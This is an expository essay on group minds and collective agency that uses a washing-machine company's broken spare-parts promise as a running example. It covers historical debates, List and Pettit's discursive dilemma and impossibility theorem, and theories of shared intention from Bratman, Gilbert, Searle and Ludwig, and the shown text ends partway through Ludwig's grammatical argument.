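# Group Minds, Collective Agents and Shared Meaning

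## What it means to ask whether a group has a mind

A group mind is a mind that belongs to a group as a whole, in addition to the minds of its members. Lawyers, sociologists, psychologists and philosophers have argued over whether group minds exist. The debate now takes place mainly in social ontology, the branch of philosophy that studies what social things there are and what they consist in. People often say that a firm wants to expand or that a nation remembers a war. They may mean this literally, or as shorthand for what many individuals want and remember.

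A company that sells washing machines promises its customers spare parts for ten years, but in the sixth year the parts stop coming. The manager who wrote the promise meant it, and has since retired. The finance committee cut the warehouse budget without knowing what the warehouse was for. The new head of service found the shelves empty and truthfully told callers so. Customers say the company broke its promise, and they seem to be right, though it is hard to find an employee who broke one. Is the company one thing, which promised and then failed to deliver, or is "the company" a convenient name for these people and a few hundred others?

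### Four questions inside one

Asking whether the company is "one thing" combines at least four questions, about coordination, agency, cognition and consciousness, and the answers may differ.

Members of a group coordinate when each adjusts what they do to what the others do, as when a warehouse packs what the sales desk has sold. Coordination is common even in groups that nobody thinks have goals of their own, such as the drivers on a busy road, who keep their distance and let each other merge.

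*Group Agency* (Shussett 2024) defines agency as the capacity or potential to act, and reports a general view that an action also needs a suitable intention behind it, so a mere accident does not count. A group agent is then a group that itself holds beliefs and goals and acts on them, over and above what its members each do. Rational unity would make its many parts one subject, meaning that its attitudes are consistent enough to guide its actions. Suppose a company intends to supply parts, believes that it cannot do so without a full warehouse, and plans to empty the warehouse. Its plan conflicts with its intention and belief, and an agent has to keep such attitudes consistent. A single lapse would not disqualify the company, since people lapse too, but a company that never noticed or repaired such conflicts would be a poor candidate for agency.

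A group has cognitive unity when its people, files and machines work as one system that takes in, stores and uses information. The company's fault register might be part of such a system. An engineer in one city redesigns a pump because of a failure that a repairer in another city recorded in the register, though the two have never spoken. A group can have this kind of cognition without much agency. Volunteer weather observers can pool their readings into a forecast that none of them could make alone, and their network doesn't need goals of its own to do this.

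A subject has phenomenal consciousness, or experience, when there is something it is like to be that subject. When a person hears a bell and sees a flash, both are part of one field of experience, which is called phenomenal unity. If one person hears the bell and another sees the flash, nobody has both experiences, however quickly they tell each other. To ask whether the company has experience is to ask whether anything besides the staff feels embarrassed when the complaints arrive. Good bookkeeping and consistent plans do not answer that question. A writer may use the phrase "group mind" for a system that thinks or plans without claiming that the system feels.

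### The terms of the dispute

How far a company could meet these conditions depends on what a mental state is. Functionalists define a mental state by what it does, not by what it is made of. On their view, the company believes that a pump is faulty if something in it, perhaps an entry in the fault register, leads it to recall machines and change supplier as such a belief would. This makes group minds at least conceivable, because the definition does not require a brain. Shussett reports that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit take a functionalist view of this sort and judge a candidate agent by how it interacts with its environment. Anyone who thinks that beliefs require living tissue or experience will reject this view.

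Functionalists usually accept multiple realizability, the idea that many different lower-level arrangements can produce the same higher-level state. The company can reach the same decision to end the spare-parts scheme through a board vote, an order from the chair, or a memo to which nobody objects. So the decision can't be identified with any particular pattern of raised hands and signatures.

The decision still depends on such patterns. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience, meaning that the higher-level facts cannot differ unless the lower-level facts differ. The company's policy on parts, for example, cannot change while every employee, record and instruction stays the same. Supervenience rules out a company spirit that is independent of the staff and the files. But it is a weak claim that both believers and disbelievers in group agents can accept, because it does not settle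 whether the policy is real or whether anyone needs to mention it in an explanation.

Group-agent realism is the view that some groups literally are agents. A realist who says that a company broke its promise may mean that the company itself made a commitment and then failed to act on it. Fictionalism is the view that such talk is useful but not literally true. A fictionalist can say the same sentence the way a reader says that Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street, though talking about the company this way also has practical uses, such as helping people get refunds.

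Methodological individualism is the doctrine that social scientists should explain social events by the attitudes and actions of individuals. An individualist would explain the empty shelves by the finance director's worry about the next quarter and the buyers' habit of doing as they are told. The individualist can grant that companies exist, own warehouses and owe money, but denies that the company, as distinct from the people in it, is any part of the explanation.

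### From excommunication to the "group fallacy"

Medieval church lawyers faced a practical version of the problem when they asked whether a judge could excommunicate an entire cathedral chapter or town. Pope Innocent IV, who had taught canon law before his election in 1243, held that a judge could not. Anello (2022) sets out his reasoning in *Perpetual by Nature*. Innocent let a college of clergy swear an oath through a single representative because the college is treated as a person in corporate business. But he also held that words such as "chapter" and "people" are names in law and do not name persons. He further argued that excommunicating a corporate body would be unfair, because the body stays the same while its members change, and the sentence would fall on people who joined long after the offence.

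*La tradición canónica sobre la responsabilidad penal de universitates y collegia* (Viejo-Ximénez, 2022) traces the better-known reason, that a corporate body has no soul, to William Durand rather than Innocent. Durand, a lawyer who died in 1296, was explaining a ruling that Innocent had issued on 21 April 1246. The ruling forbade the excommunication of corporate bodies and reserved the penalty for their guilty members. Innocent still accepted that a claimant could sue a corporate body and that a judge could fine it for the wrongs of its officers, and canon law continued to recognise corporate offences until 1983.

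So a chapter could swear, own land and pay a fine, and still lack whatever excommunication affects. It would be rash to read a theory of mind into this. The philosopher John Dewey (1926) warned against doing so in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality*. He argued that "person" in law means whatever the law makes it mean, roughly a unit that bears rights and duties, and that jurists had confused themselves by looking for an inner essence common to human beings and corporations. On that reading, a customer can sue the washing-machine company whether or not it has beliefs, and winning the case would not settle whether it does.

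In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim described the beliefs and sentiments common to a society's average members as a system with a life of its own. Two years later, in *The Rules of Sociological Method*, he used the term "social facts" for ways of acting, thinking and feeling that come to individuals from outside and constrain them. Currency is an example, since a shopper who tries to pay with other money is likely to be refused. Durkheim used "collective representations" for ideas, especially religious ones, that members of a society share and that no single member devised. He suggested that these ideas depend on individual minds but are not found in any one of them, much as a thought depends on brain cells but is not found in any one cell. This view treats shared ideas as real and able to influence people, but it does not imply that a society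 has experiences.

In *The Group Mind*, the psychologist William McDougall (1920) studied organised groups rather than mere crowds. He was especially interested in nations, whose traditions and purposes outlast any particular gathering of people. A university, for example, can go on while its buildings and professors change, so he concluded that it consists in an organised system of relations and traditions that is mental in kind. His case for a group mind did not rest on a collective consciousness.

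Floyd Allport, an American psychologist who wanted psychology to be an experimental science of behaviour, thought it was a mistake to talk about group minds. In *Social Psychology* (1924), he declared that any psychology of groups must be "essentially and entirely a psychology of individuals". He accepted shorthand such as "The army captured the city", because everyone understands that soldiers did it. But he objected to saying that a crowd feels or wills, since readers might then look for a feeling or a will apart from those of the people present. In *The Group Fallacy in Relation to Social Science* (1924), he named this error the group fallacy and defined it as using the group as a whole, rather than the individuals in it, as the principle of explanation.

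Allport's several arguments vary in strength. One is that consciousness depends on a nervous system, which individuals have and a crowd does not. This is a serious objection to group experience if a group would need its own nervous system to have experiences. It is a weaker objection to group agency or group cognition. Allport himself held that consciousness never causes behaviour, even in a single person, so its absence from a group could hardly settle whether groups help to explain what happens.

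Another argument is that explaining a crowd's behavior by the nature of crowds is circular. Saying that a mob turned violent because crowds are violent and irrational only explains what this mob did by what mobs generally do. It also doesn't explain why crowds behave differently. Allport asked why one crowd whips farmers who stay away from church, while another loots grocery stores and another lynches Black people. This objection seems decisive against theories that give every crowd the same temperament. It has less force against a theory that traces one company's broken promise to that company's own voting rule or lines of reporting, because other companies have other rules and the theory can explain what difference they make.

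He replied to the university example that a tradition may not need any particular individuals but does need some, and that it exists only in their attitudes and habits. If all the members died at once, the so-called group mind would go with them. That is true, but it shows only that a group mind would depend on its members. A person's thoughts would also vanish if all the person's neurons died, and nobody infers from this that there are no thoughts. McDougall needed to show that the organisation has some effect that a list of the members' separate habits would miss, and his critic needed to rebut that claim.

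Contemporaries noticed other gaps in Allport's attack. In *Review of F. H. Allport's "The Group Fallacy and Social Science"*, the anthropologist Alexander Goldenweiser (1924) complained that it lumped together different opponents, since Herbert Spencer compared society to an organism but never credited it with a psyche. In *Discussion of F. H. Allport's "The Group Fallacy and Social Science"*, the sociologist Emory Bogardus (1924) argued that if there is a group fallacy, there is an "individual" fallacy too, because a person is as much a product of relationships as an independent unit. Bogardus's argument does not show that groups have minds, but it does challenge the idea that individuals supply a starting point free of anything social.

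The fallacy Allport alleged was an error in how people explain things, as he later stressed. In *Institutional Behavior* (1933), he said that his earlier papers had not questioned whether collective entities exist and had only pleaded for care with the concepts. In *The Contemporary Appraisal of an Old Problem* (1961), he complained that writers were still reifying groups as "agents".

### One act under two descriptions

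Even if everybody agreed that groups have no minds, a further question about explanation would remain. At the washing-machine company's annual meeting, the chair proposes to end the spare-parts scheme, and a shareholder's arm goes up. A physiologist can explain that signals travelled down motor nerves and muscles in the shoulder contracted, while the company secretary can describe the same event as the shareholder voting.

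The physiologist's description explains why the arm rose at that moment and how fast, and it helps predict what would happen if the nerve were damaged. It leaves out why the secretary then added one to a total, and why a warehouse two hundred miles away cancelled its orders the following week. A waiter who made the same movement would have changed nothing, while a shareholder who said "aye" or ticked a paper, where the rules allowed it, would have had the same effect as one who raised an arm. Explaining that pattern requires mentioning shares, motions and the rule that a raised hand counts as a vote. The secretary's description includes these but leaves out how the arm got off the table. A psychological description, that the shareholder was tired of paying for old pumps and wanted the scheme to end, falls somewhere between the two.

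Each of these is a level of explanation, meaning a vocabulary and a set of regularities that one can use to explain an event. The secretary relies on shared meaning, the public significance that an act or object has within a practice. Social constructionists, who hold that social practices produce and maintain some or all categories, facts or selves, make such meaning central to their accounts of conduct. Their critics may reply that a complete physical account of everyone in the room, including the secretary's brain, would already cover whatever the vote brought about. That dispute is about whether the higher-level description adds anything, and not yet about who or what has a mind.

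Neither issue settles the other. Someone might credit an ant colony with a mind because it processes information as one system, though ants have no motions, votes or promises. Shussett describes the philosopher John Searle's distinction between brute facts, which need no human institutions to exist, and institutional facts, which are facts only by human agreement, as when people treat a piece of paper as money. Yet Searle places intentions in individual human minds. Someone who follows him can say that the shareholder really voted and the motion really passed, and still deny that the meeting had any mind besides those of the people who attended.

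## The case that some groups are agents in their own right

Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that some groups have beliefs and goals of their own, and that a group may even accept something that every one of its members rejects. They accept that only individual people raise their hands, sign letters and cancel orders. List's *Group agency and social ontology* summarises their 2011 book on the subject. They think good social science often has to attribute intentional states, such as beliefs and aims, to groups as well as individuals. They also argue that group agency has "individualistic" foundations in what the members think and do.

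### What an agent needs

They define an agent without mentioning groups. An agent has states that depict how things are, called representations, and states that specify how things should be, called motivations. It can also act on both, so when it represents the world as falling short of what it wants, it acts to change it. A robot vacuum cleaner does this in a small way when it registers dust in a corner and drives there because its goal is a clean floor.

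An agent also needs enough rational unity to keep this pattern going, and its representations should change with the evidence. If a robot vacuum registered dust at random, or drove away from dust it had registered, its owner would soon conclude that it was broken and stop explaining its movements by what it represents and wants.

The washing-machine company seems to have what an agent needs. Its fault register represents which pumps have failed, its board sets goals, and its buyers order stock accordingly. However, the company has to get its representations and motivations from people who disagree. Letting the majority decide each question, though an obvious method, is unreliable even when every member's views are consistent.

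### Three consistent judges and an inconsistent court

Suppose a customer sues the company over the missing spare parts, and three judges hear the case. By law, the company is liable if and only if it had a valid contract with the customer and broke it. Judge A thinks the contract was valid and the company broke it. Judge B thinks the contract was valid but the company didn't break it, perhaps because the small print let the company offer a refund instead. Judge C thinks the company did what the contract prohibited, but that the contract was invalid.

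| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge B | yes | no | no |
| Judge C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

None of the judges has made a mistake in reasoning. But if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the company broke it, and that the company is not liable. That contradicts the law the court is applying.

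The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to cases of this kind, and List and Pettit (2002) used one of their examples in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. The court could avoid the contradiction by voting only on liability, in which case the company wins by two to one, or by voting only on contract and breach and inferring liability from the results, in which case the customer wins. Legal scholars call this difference between the two procedures the "doctrinal paradox". List and Pettit concluded more generally that a group can't always both follow its members on every question and keep its own views consistent. They call this the discursive dilemma because it can arise wherever people discuss connected questions, even where no legal doctrine applies.

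It arises because different people make up the different majorities. A and B believe in the contract, A and C believe in the breach, and only A believes in both. In another of their examples, nobody accepts every premise. Three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They have agreed to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can bear the loss of pay. Each of them doubts a different one of these three points, so every premise has a two-to-one majority, but all three employees reject the pay sacrifice. If the company follows the majority on each premise, it will adopt a plan that none of them supports.

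A group can face this problem even if it never votes on several connected questions at once, because its earlier decisions constrain later ones. List and Pettit imagine a political party whose members vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September the party must decide whether to cut other spending. If it has also promised not to borrow, the earlier votes have more or less settled the question, and a majority may dislike the answer. The party then has to overrule its members or go back on an earlier decision or promise.

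Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group with declared purposes will face this dilemma and is bound to resolve it by imposing reason on the collective as a whole. He calls such groups "social integrates" and regards them as intentional subjects, and even as persons of an institutional kind. His claim may be too strong as a prediction, since political parties do publish inconsistent programmes, but it is more plausible as a condition of success. A party that never reconciled its promises could not carry them all out, and voters would have little reason to rely on what it said.

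### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps the court just needs a better voting rule. List and Pettit proved that a large family of rules has the same defect.

A group of at least two people judges two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation, "not both P and Q". In the court, P is the claim that there was a valid contract and Q is the claim of breach. Members either accept a proposition or don't, with no degrees of acceptance. Each member's set of judgments is complete, so for every proposition it includes either that proposition or its negation. It is consistent, so it never includes both. It is also deductively closed, so it includes any proposition on the list that the member's other judgments entail. A judgment aggregation function is a rule that combines the members' sets into one set for the group. The group's set should also be complete, consistent and deductively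 closed.

List and Pettit place three conditions on the rule. Universal domain requires it to work for every possible combination of members' judgments, provided each member is rational in the sense just described. Anonymity requires the result to stay the same if members swap their sets of judgments, so no member has special weight. Systematicity requires the group's judgment on a proposition to depend only on which members accept it, and in the same way for every proposition. The theorem is that no rule meets all three conditions and always gives the group a complete, consistent and deductively closed set of judgments.

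Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many people accept it. So if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or reject both. In the court, two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both P and Q", so the court must accept all three propositions or none.

If the court accepts all three, it contradicts itself by accepting P and Q while denying that both hold. If it accepts none of them, completeness forces it to accept "P and Q", because it has rejected the negation. But "P and Q" entails P, which it has also rejected. The same argument works for any larger odd number of judges. Adding one judge who accepts both premises and one who rejects both gives each of the three propositions one more supporter, so their support stays equal. With an even number of judges, half could accept "P and Q"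 while the other half deny it. The court must then accept both propositions, which is a contradiction, or neither, which violates completeness.

The argument applies to majority voting, to rules that require two-thirds support or unanimity, and even to a rule under which the minority wins. The theorem shows only that no rule of this type works well for every combination of views. Majority voting works well for many of them, so the theorem doesn't show that groups are usually irrational.

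Systematicity is the most questionable condition, as List and Pettit acknowledge. It requires the group to treat all its questions alike, and a judge may well object that liability differs from the other questions because the law makes it depend on them. Giving up systematicity is one of the main ways to avoid the impossibility result, though theorists have since proved similar results that use other conditions instead.

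### The ways out and what they cost

Each way out gives up one of the conditions on the rule or one of the demands on the group's judgments. A group might give up universal domain by trying to bring its members' views closer together before they vote. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that this can work without complete agreement, as long as the members' views show "unidimensional alignment". This means the members could stand in a line such that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is in the majority on every question. The group therefore ends up with that person's views, which are consistent because the person is.

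Judges A, B and C can't form such a line. A alone accepts liability, B alone denies the breach and C alone denies the contract, so each would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends. Discussion might change this, but it might also push them further apart, and the court has to give a verdict in the meantime.

A quicker option is to give up anonymity, either by letting one person's judgments stand as the group's or by letting a small board step in when the votes conflict. List and Pettit think that many companies implicitly work this way, with directors who keep the company's views consistent and shareholders who can revolt if the directors do it badly. This makes the group's views consistent, but the more power one person has, the less reason there is to say that the group has a view.

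A group can also give up completeness and leave some questions open, for example by accepting only what nearly everyone accepts. If there are k questions, a threshold of more than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. With ten questions, the group accepts an answer only if more than nine-tenths of its members do. Fewer than a tenth then reject any one accepted answer, so even if different people reject each of the ten, at least one member accepts them all. Because that member is consistent, the group's answers are too. The drawback is that the group may decide very little. The court has three questions, so it needs more than two-thirds support, which means all three judges must agree. It would have no view on the contract, the breach or the company's liability.

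List and Pettit dismiss two other options. A group could accept contradictions, or it could accept premises and refuse to draw the conclusions that follow. They find it hard to see how such irrational judgments could guide action.

That leaves systematicity, which a group can drop by picking out some propositions as premises, taking a majority vote on those, and accepting whatever follows from the results. The premises must be logically independent of each other, or the paradox could reappear among them. Under this premise-based procedure, the court finds the company liable, although two of its three judges think it isn't, and the employees give up a pay rise that all three of them want to keep.

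People may disagree about which propositions are the premises. The court could instead accept the majority's views that there was a contract and that the company isn't liable, and conclude that there was no breach. List and Pettit admit that nothing independent marks some propositions as premises, and that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. So whoever chooses the premises may decide the case. This is a serious worry about fairness but less of one about agency, since an individual who discovers a contradiction in her beliefs also has to decide which of them to give up.

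### What the group's view depends on

Under the premise-based procedure, the court's verdict on liability can change even though none of the judges changes their mind about liability. This matters a great deal to the two philosophers. Suppose Judge C reverses his view on both premises, and now thinks that the contract was valid but that the company didn't break it. He still thinks that the company isn't liable, and his colleagues haven't changed their minds about anything. Only Judge A now believes that there was a breach, so the court's verdict changes from liable to not liable.

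It follows that the court's view on liability supervenes on the judges' views on all the questions taken together, given the procedure they follow, and not on their views on liability alone. List and Pettit therefore hold that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes as a whole, but not proposition by proposition, which is usually called holistic supervenience. On this view, the members' attitudes and conduct fix everything about the group's attitudes, but a group's belief isn't just the belief that most of its members have.

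An opponent might object that this doesn't by itself show that the court is an agent. Suppose a magazine sends the questions about contract and breach to three strangers and prints the verdict that follows from the majority answers. The printed verdict depends on the strangers' answers in the same holistic way, but the three strangers aren't an agent. They have no common goal, they do nothing as a result of the verdict, and none of them will notice if next month's verdict contradicts this month's.

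The strangers do not meet the rest of the definition. If the members of a group regularly check its new judgments against its old ones, repair the conflicts, and act on the result, the group comes much closer to being an agent. The theorem helps explain why members have to make this effort, since no rule of the kind it covers can guarantee that the group's judgments will be consistent. Holistic supervenience shows only that "the company believes this" need not be shorthand for "most people in the company believe this".

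Talk of a group's judgments might still be shorthand for a longer description of its members' judgments. An individualist could translate "the court finds the company liable" into a full list of the judges' opinions and the rule for combining them. A realist can reply that this list includes unnecessary detail. Three judges' yes-or-no views on whether there was a contract and whether it was breached can combine in 64 ways, 16 of which lead to a finding of liability under the premise-based procedure. A lawyer who wants to know whether the company will have to pay needs only the finding, not which of the 16 combinations produced it. Functionalists rely on this kind of multiple realizability.

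The reply is only as good as the predictions it supports. Moen's *Redundant Group Agency* argues that these are often poor, because members have incentives to misreport their beliefs when they vote. Other critics object that the members' attitudes already cause everything the group does, so the group's attitudes cause nothing further.

### Telling a group agent from a collection of people

In *How to tell if a group is an agent*, Pettit argues that in practice only evidence from direct or indirect interpersonal interaction can establish that a group is an agent. Other evidence may also be relevant when judging whether an individual person is an agent.

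Watching a group might not be enough to show that it is an agent. Someone who follows a washing-machine company's vans all day will see people driving vans, and can explain everything they do by what the drivers want. A customer who writes to the company for a part can learn more. When she points out that its reply contradicts a letter from last year, the company apologises and sends the part. Even if four employees handled the correspondence without knowing about one another, she has been dealing with something that keeps track of what it has said and can correct itself. Pettit concludes that the group agents people recognise can all make contracts and commitments with others, as individuals can.

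He has also set out how members must organise a group for it to have this ability. The group must be able to change its methods as its goals require. Its members must knowingly, though not always willingly, follow the guidance of a single voice. That voice may belong to an authorised spokesperson, or the members may construct it through a procedure, as the judges do when they combine their votes. The group can then make commitments and keep them. The bus queue has no such voice, so a passer-by who wanted an agreement with it would have to ask each person separately.

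The test is harder to apply to companies that exist mainly on paper. A shell company with one owner can legally sign contracts, and it may keep all of them. But whatever it appears to believe or want is just what the owner believes or wants. Pettit thinks realism about groups is "redundant" if people can say everything it implies by talking about individuals. He makes this complaint about Thomas Hobbes's theory, on which a group becomes an agent by authorising someone to speak for it. So being able to make a contract can't be enough for the kind of agency he has in mind. The group's commitments also have to come from its own way of forming views, and an outsider may not be able to tell from the letters whether they do.

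In *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, Pettit (2014) rejects three ways of denying that group agents are real. Some people think that calling a group an agent is only a metaphor, as when a sailor calls the sea cruel. Others think that the agency really belongs to some other individual or set of individuals, for whom the group is a front. A third view is that a theory of the social world can do without group agents.

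Pettit's theory is strongest against the idea that a group is only a front for its members. If the three employees' company adopts the pay sacrifice, the judgment that the sacrifice is worth making can't belong to any of the employees, because they all reject it. Pettit argues that people who want a group to have the rationality that any agent needs must give it an identity and integrity of its own. The metaphor view also has trouble accounting for the customer's letters. People expect a company to explain itself and keep its word, and they plan around its answers, but nobody expects this of the sea. The charge that group agents are dispensable in theory is harder to answer, because it depends on how well explanations that mention them compare with those that don't. The dilemma shows that a group can hold a view that its members reject, but not how often anyone needs to mention that view.

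### Rovane's objection

The philosopher Carol Rovane, who also believes in group agents, objects that List and Pettit don't take the idea far enough. She argues that they can't be realists about group agents and also keep a special place for human beings as natural persons. If rational unity is what makes a group an agent, it must also be what makes a human being an agent. But in her view rational unity is always the product of effort and will, and human beings don't have it just because each of them has one body and one brain. Somebody who wants to save money, move to a bigger house and work fewer hours has to decide what to give up, and until she does, her attitudes conflict much as the court's do.

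In Rovane's view, the effort can produce one agent who lasts for a whole human life, an agent that spans several human beings, or several agents within one human being. At work, the company's finance director thinks about the next quarter and the cost of the warehouse, and disregards the fact that her mother owns one of the washing machines. At home she thinks about her mother. Rovane would count the director's thoughts at work as part of the company's point of view. She calls that point of view bigger than a human being, and means it literally, because the thoughts that make it up are spread across several people's lives. The rest of the director's thinking belongs to a point of view that is smaller than a human being.

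Rovane thinks that when a group achieves rational unity, its members typically lose some of their own. She contrasts this with Jean-Jacques Rousseau's and John Rawls's picture of politics, in which citizens decide matters together but each remains a complete and separate agent. She thinks List and Pettit also picture groups this way, and that the picture doesn't fit the groups that are the best candidates for agency.

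They might reply that the director can always ask herself whether to resign. To answer, she must consider the company's plans, her mother's washing machine and her own mortgage together, and the company can't do that for her. People do resign, and some leak documents as they leave, so it seems unlikely that work usually splits a person into separate agents. But Rovane can accept all this. Asking whether to resign is an example of the effort she describes, and a person can go for years without making it.

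List and Pettit could also say that human beings matter in a special way because they can suffer. That may well be true, and List treats group consciousness as a separate topic from group agency. But this defence relies on what human beings experience rather than on their being agents, so it does not answer Rovane's argument about agency.

### What a group agent consists of

In a July conference talk, Berrutti (2026) said it is generally accepted that agency requires matter, because an action has to start somewhere. Berrutti cites Hess (2025) for the consequence that group agents are material objects, not mind-like things that exist apart from their members. If a company is an agent, one can then ask which material object it is.

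The simplest account of how members relate to a group is that they are parts of it, as wheels are parts of a bicycle. Collins (2023) defends a view of this kind, which philosophers call mereological. Berrutti objects that it makes the relation between members and group transitive, which it must not be. Parthood normally carries over from one level to the next, so if the finance director is part of the company and her kidney is part of her, her kidney is part of the company. Membership doesn't work like this, since a person can belong to a club that belongs to a national federation without being a member of the federation.

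Berrutti proposes instead that the members constitute the group, in the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker's sense of the word. A block of marble constitutes a statue but isn't the same thing as the statue, because the marble existed before the statue did. On this view, people constitute a company in the right circumstances without being parts of it, so it doesn't follow that their kidneys are parts of the company too. Other philosophers have already suggested that members constitute groups, but Berrutti argues that these philosophers either choose the wrong material object as the source of the group's actions or reintroduce the part-whole relation.

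Collins may be able to keep her view by accepting that the director's kidney is part of the company in a thin sense, but denying that every part of a company is a member of it. This sounds odd, but so do many true claims about parts. The dispute may also matter less than it seems for functionalists such as List and Pettit, because they judge whether something is an agent by what it does.

Both accounts also have to allow for changes in membership, since a company can outlast its founders, as Innocent IV's cathedral chapter outlasted its canons. If the washing-machine company's beliefs about pumps depend partly on its fault register, an account that mentions only its members may leave out part of what produces its actions.

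## Acting together without a group mind: shared intention and joint commitment

The group agents that List and Pettit describe need some organisation, such as a voting procedure or a spokesperson. Two people out for a walk have neither, yet they say "we're walking to the bank", and they seem to mean more than that each of them happens to be going there. Such remarks draw on what philosophers call collective intentionality, the capacity of minds to be jointly directed at a goal, object or state of affairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* reports that most people in the debate accept some version of two claims that are in tension. The first is that a shared intention is more than a sum of individual intentions, and the second is that every intention belongs to some individual.

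In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Margaret Gilbert (2022) discusses José and Marta, who are walking to the bank together. Suppose José goes home halfway there without a word. Marta seems to have a complaint against him that a stranger walking behind them would not have. Philosophers disagree about what José has broken, if anything, and about whether "we" ever referred to anything more than José and Marta.

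### Plans that fit together

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Michael Bratman (2022) tries to build shared intentions out of the ordinary intentions of individuals. He begins with one person's plans. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month has to buy a ticket at some point, and can't also buy one to Paris for the same day. She can decide later how to get from the airport. Her plan is partial, and to be rational she must fill it in, keep it consistent with her other plans, and not reconsider it without new information.

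Bratman thinks the same requirements can hold two people together if their plans have the right content. For José and Marta, his conditions come to this:

1. Each intends that the two of them walk to the bank.
2. Each intends that this happen partly through the other's intention. Marta can't intend to drag José there.
3. Each intends that their more detailed plans fit together, and that they respond to each other in ways that keep the walk going.
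4. Other things being equal, each will keep the intention if, and only if, the other does.
5. All this is largely out in the open between them.

The detailed plans don't have to match. If José wants shade and Marta wants to pass the bakery, a shady street with a bakery suits them both. They may also have different reasons for going. But if Marta intends that they both get there, she has reason to help José with his heavy bag, because his arrival is part of what she intends. Bratman claims that people whose plans meet the conditions, and who act rationally on those plans, will normally be acting together. He claims only that the conditions are sufficient, and allows that other kinds of psychology might also enable people to act together.

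If José still intends that they walk to the bank when he turns off, he is acting against his own intention, and Bratman would call him irrational. If he has changed his mind, perhaps for no good reason, the shared intention is over, and Marta's own intention will normally lapse once she notices. Neither case by itself implies that he has wronged her. Bratman thinks he may well have wronged her, for example if he promised to come or led her to rely on him, but that conclusion requires a moral premise in addition to facts about their plans. Bratman also doubts that every shared intention creates obligations. The activity might be trivial or wicked, or one person might have deceived the other into it. Two admirers of Ayn Rand could announce "no obligations" and still play in a string quartet, each fitting their part to the other's.

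The analysis seems circular, because it explains walking together by an intention that "we walk together", which uses the idea it was supposed to explain. Bratman replies that the phrase inside the intention has a neutral sense, in which two strangers on the same plane are travelling together. This works well for walking, since people can walk side by side without sharing an intention. It is less clear that it works for conversation, which Bratman also counts as something people do together. Two people uttering alternate sentences near each other are not conversing, and the obvious explanation is that they aren't doing it together. There may be a longer neutral description that avoids this explanation, but someone has to produce one for each such activity.

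The account may also be circular in a second way. José can't settle by himself whether they both walk, so it's unclear how he can intend it, and Marta is in the same position. Bratman's answer relies on the fourth condition. If José knows that Marta will keep her intention as long as he keeps his, he can be fairly confident that his intention will lead them both to walk. Her intention might depend on his because she wouldn't enjoy walking alone, because she needs his help, or because they have exchanged promises.

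Gilbert finds that dependence too fragile. In *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, Gilbert (2022) imagines Dee, a buyer who wants human-like creatures to carry a table up her steps and play quartets. One firm offers creatures built to Bratman's design. Dee asks what happens if one of them changes its mind and walks off, since people can cancel their own intentions whenever they like. Bratman can reasonably answer that people do walk off, and that a theory of human beings should allow for it. Dee's question is more damaging if she also wants the remaining creature to be entitled to complain, because the design does not guarantee that.

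### A "we" inside each head

John Searle thinks that no set of individual intentions, even combined with beliefs about other people's intentions, amounts to a collective intention. In *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, Searle (2010) calls collective intentional behaviour "a primitive phenomenon". In the essay's best-known example, people sitting on the grass in a park get up when a rainstorm starts and run to a central shelter, each acting independently. On another day, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor ballet. Only the dancers are acting together, and since the movements are the same, the difference must lie in what they intend.

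Other philosophers had proposed that a person shares an intention if she intends to do her part, believes that the group can succeed, and believes that the others intend to do their parts and believe this too. Searle replied with a story about business graduates. Each intends to pursue his selfish interests, believes that this will benefit humanity, and believes that his classmates will do likewise. They meet these conditions, but they aren't working together to benefit humanity unless they have made a pact to do so. The story doesn't refute Bratman, whose conditions also require the participants to fit their plans together and respond to each other.

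In Searle's account, Marta's mind contains an intention of the form "we intend that we walk to the bank", along with something like "I am walking beside José as part of our walking there". José's mind contains the same with the names changed. Searle sets two constraints, which Ludwig (2007) quotes and endorses in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*. The first is that society consists only of individuals, so all consciousness is in individual brains. The second is that what a person intends can't depend on whether she is right about her surroundings.

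The second constraint has the strange result that Marta could have her we-intention even if José were a hallucination, or if she were a brain in a vat that had never met anyone. So when José slips away, her intention doesn't change, and she goes on we-intending for twenty yards, until she looks round. Searle can say that she is simply mistaken, like someone who reaches for a glass that isn't there. She has the intention that people have when they act together, but for those twenty yards she isn't acting with anyone.

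That reply is fair about her state of mind, but it doesn't explain what makes two we-intentions into one shared walk. In *Two Faces of Our Idea of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) objects that Searle leaves out the practical relations between the participants, and notes that he and Gilbert agree on this. *Searle and Collective Intentionality* raises a related objection: Searle's account makes social facts partly private, although people normally establish them by public evidence. This matters because Searle later built his theory of institutions, with its constitutive rules, on collective intentionality. If two people can each have a we-intention with no connection between them, something else has to explain why José's departure is Marta's business.

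### What "we walked" commits a speaker to

People are tempted to believe in a group agent distinct from its members partly because of grammar. Kirk Ludwig considers the grammatical argument for group agents powerful, but wants to show that it fails. The argument is that in "I walked to the bank", "I" refers to the walker, and "We walked to the bank" has the same form, so "we" seems to refer to a walker too, one who would be neither José nor Marta.

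He starts from an ambiguity in the sentence "We walked to the bank." On the distributive reading, it means that each of us walked there, and it would be true even if José went on Monday and Marta on Thursday. On the collective reading, it means that we went together. If the collective reading is true, so is the distributive one, but not the other way round. Suppose that José, after turning off without a word, changes his mind and reaches the bank by another street. The distributive reading is then true because each of them has walked to the bank, although they didn't walk there together.

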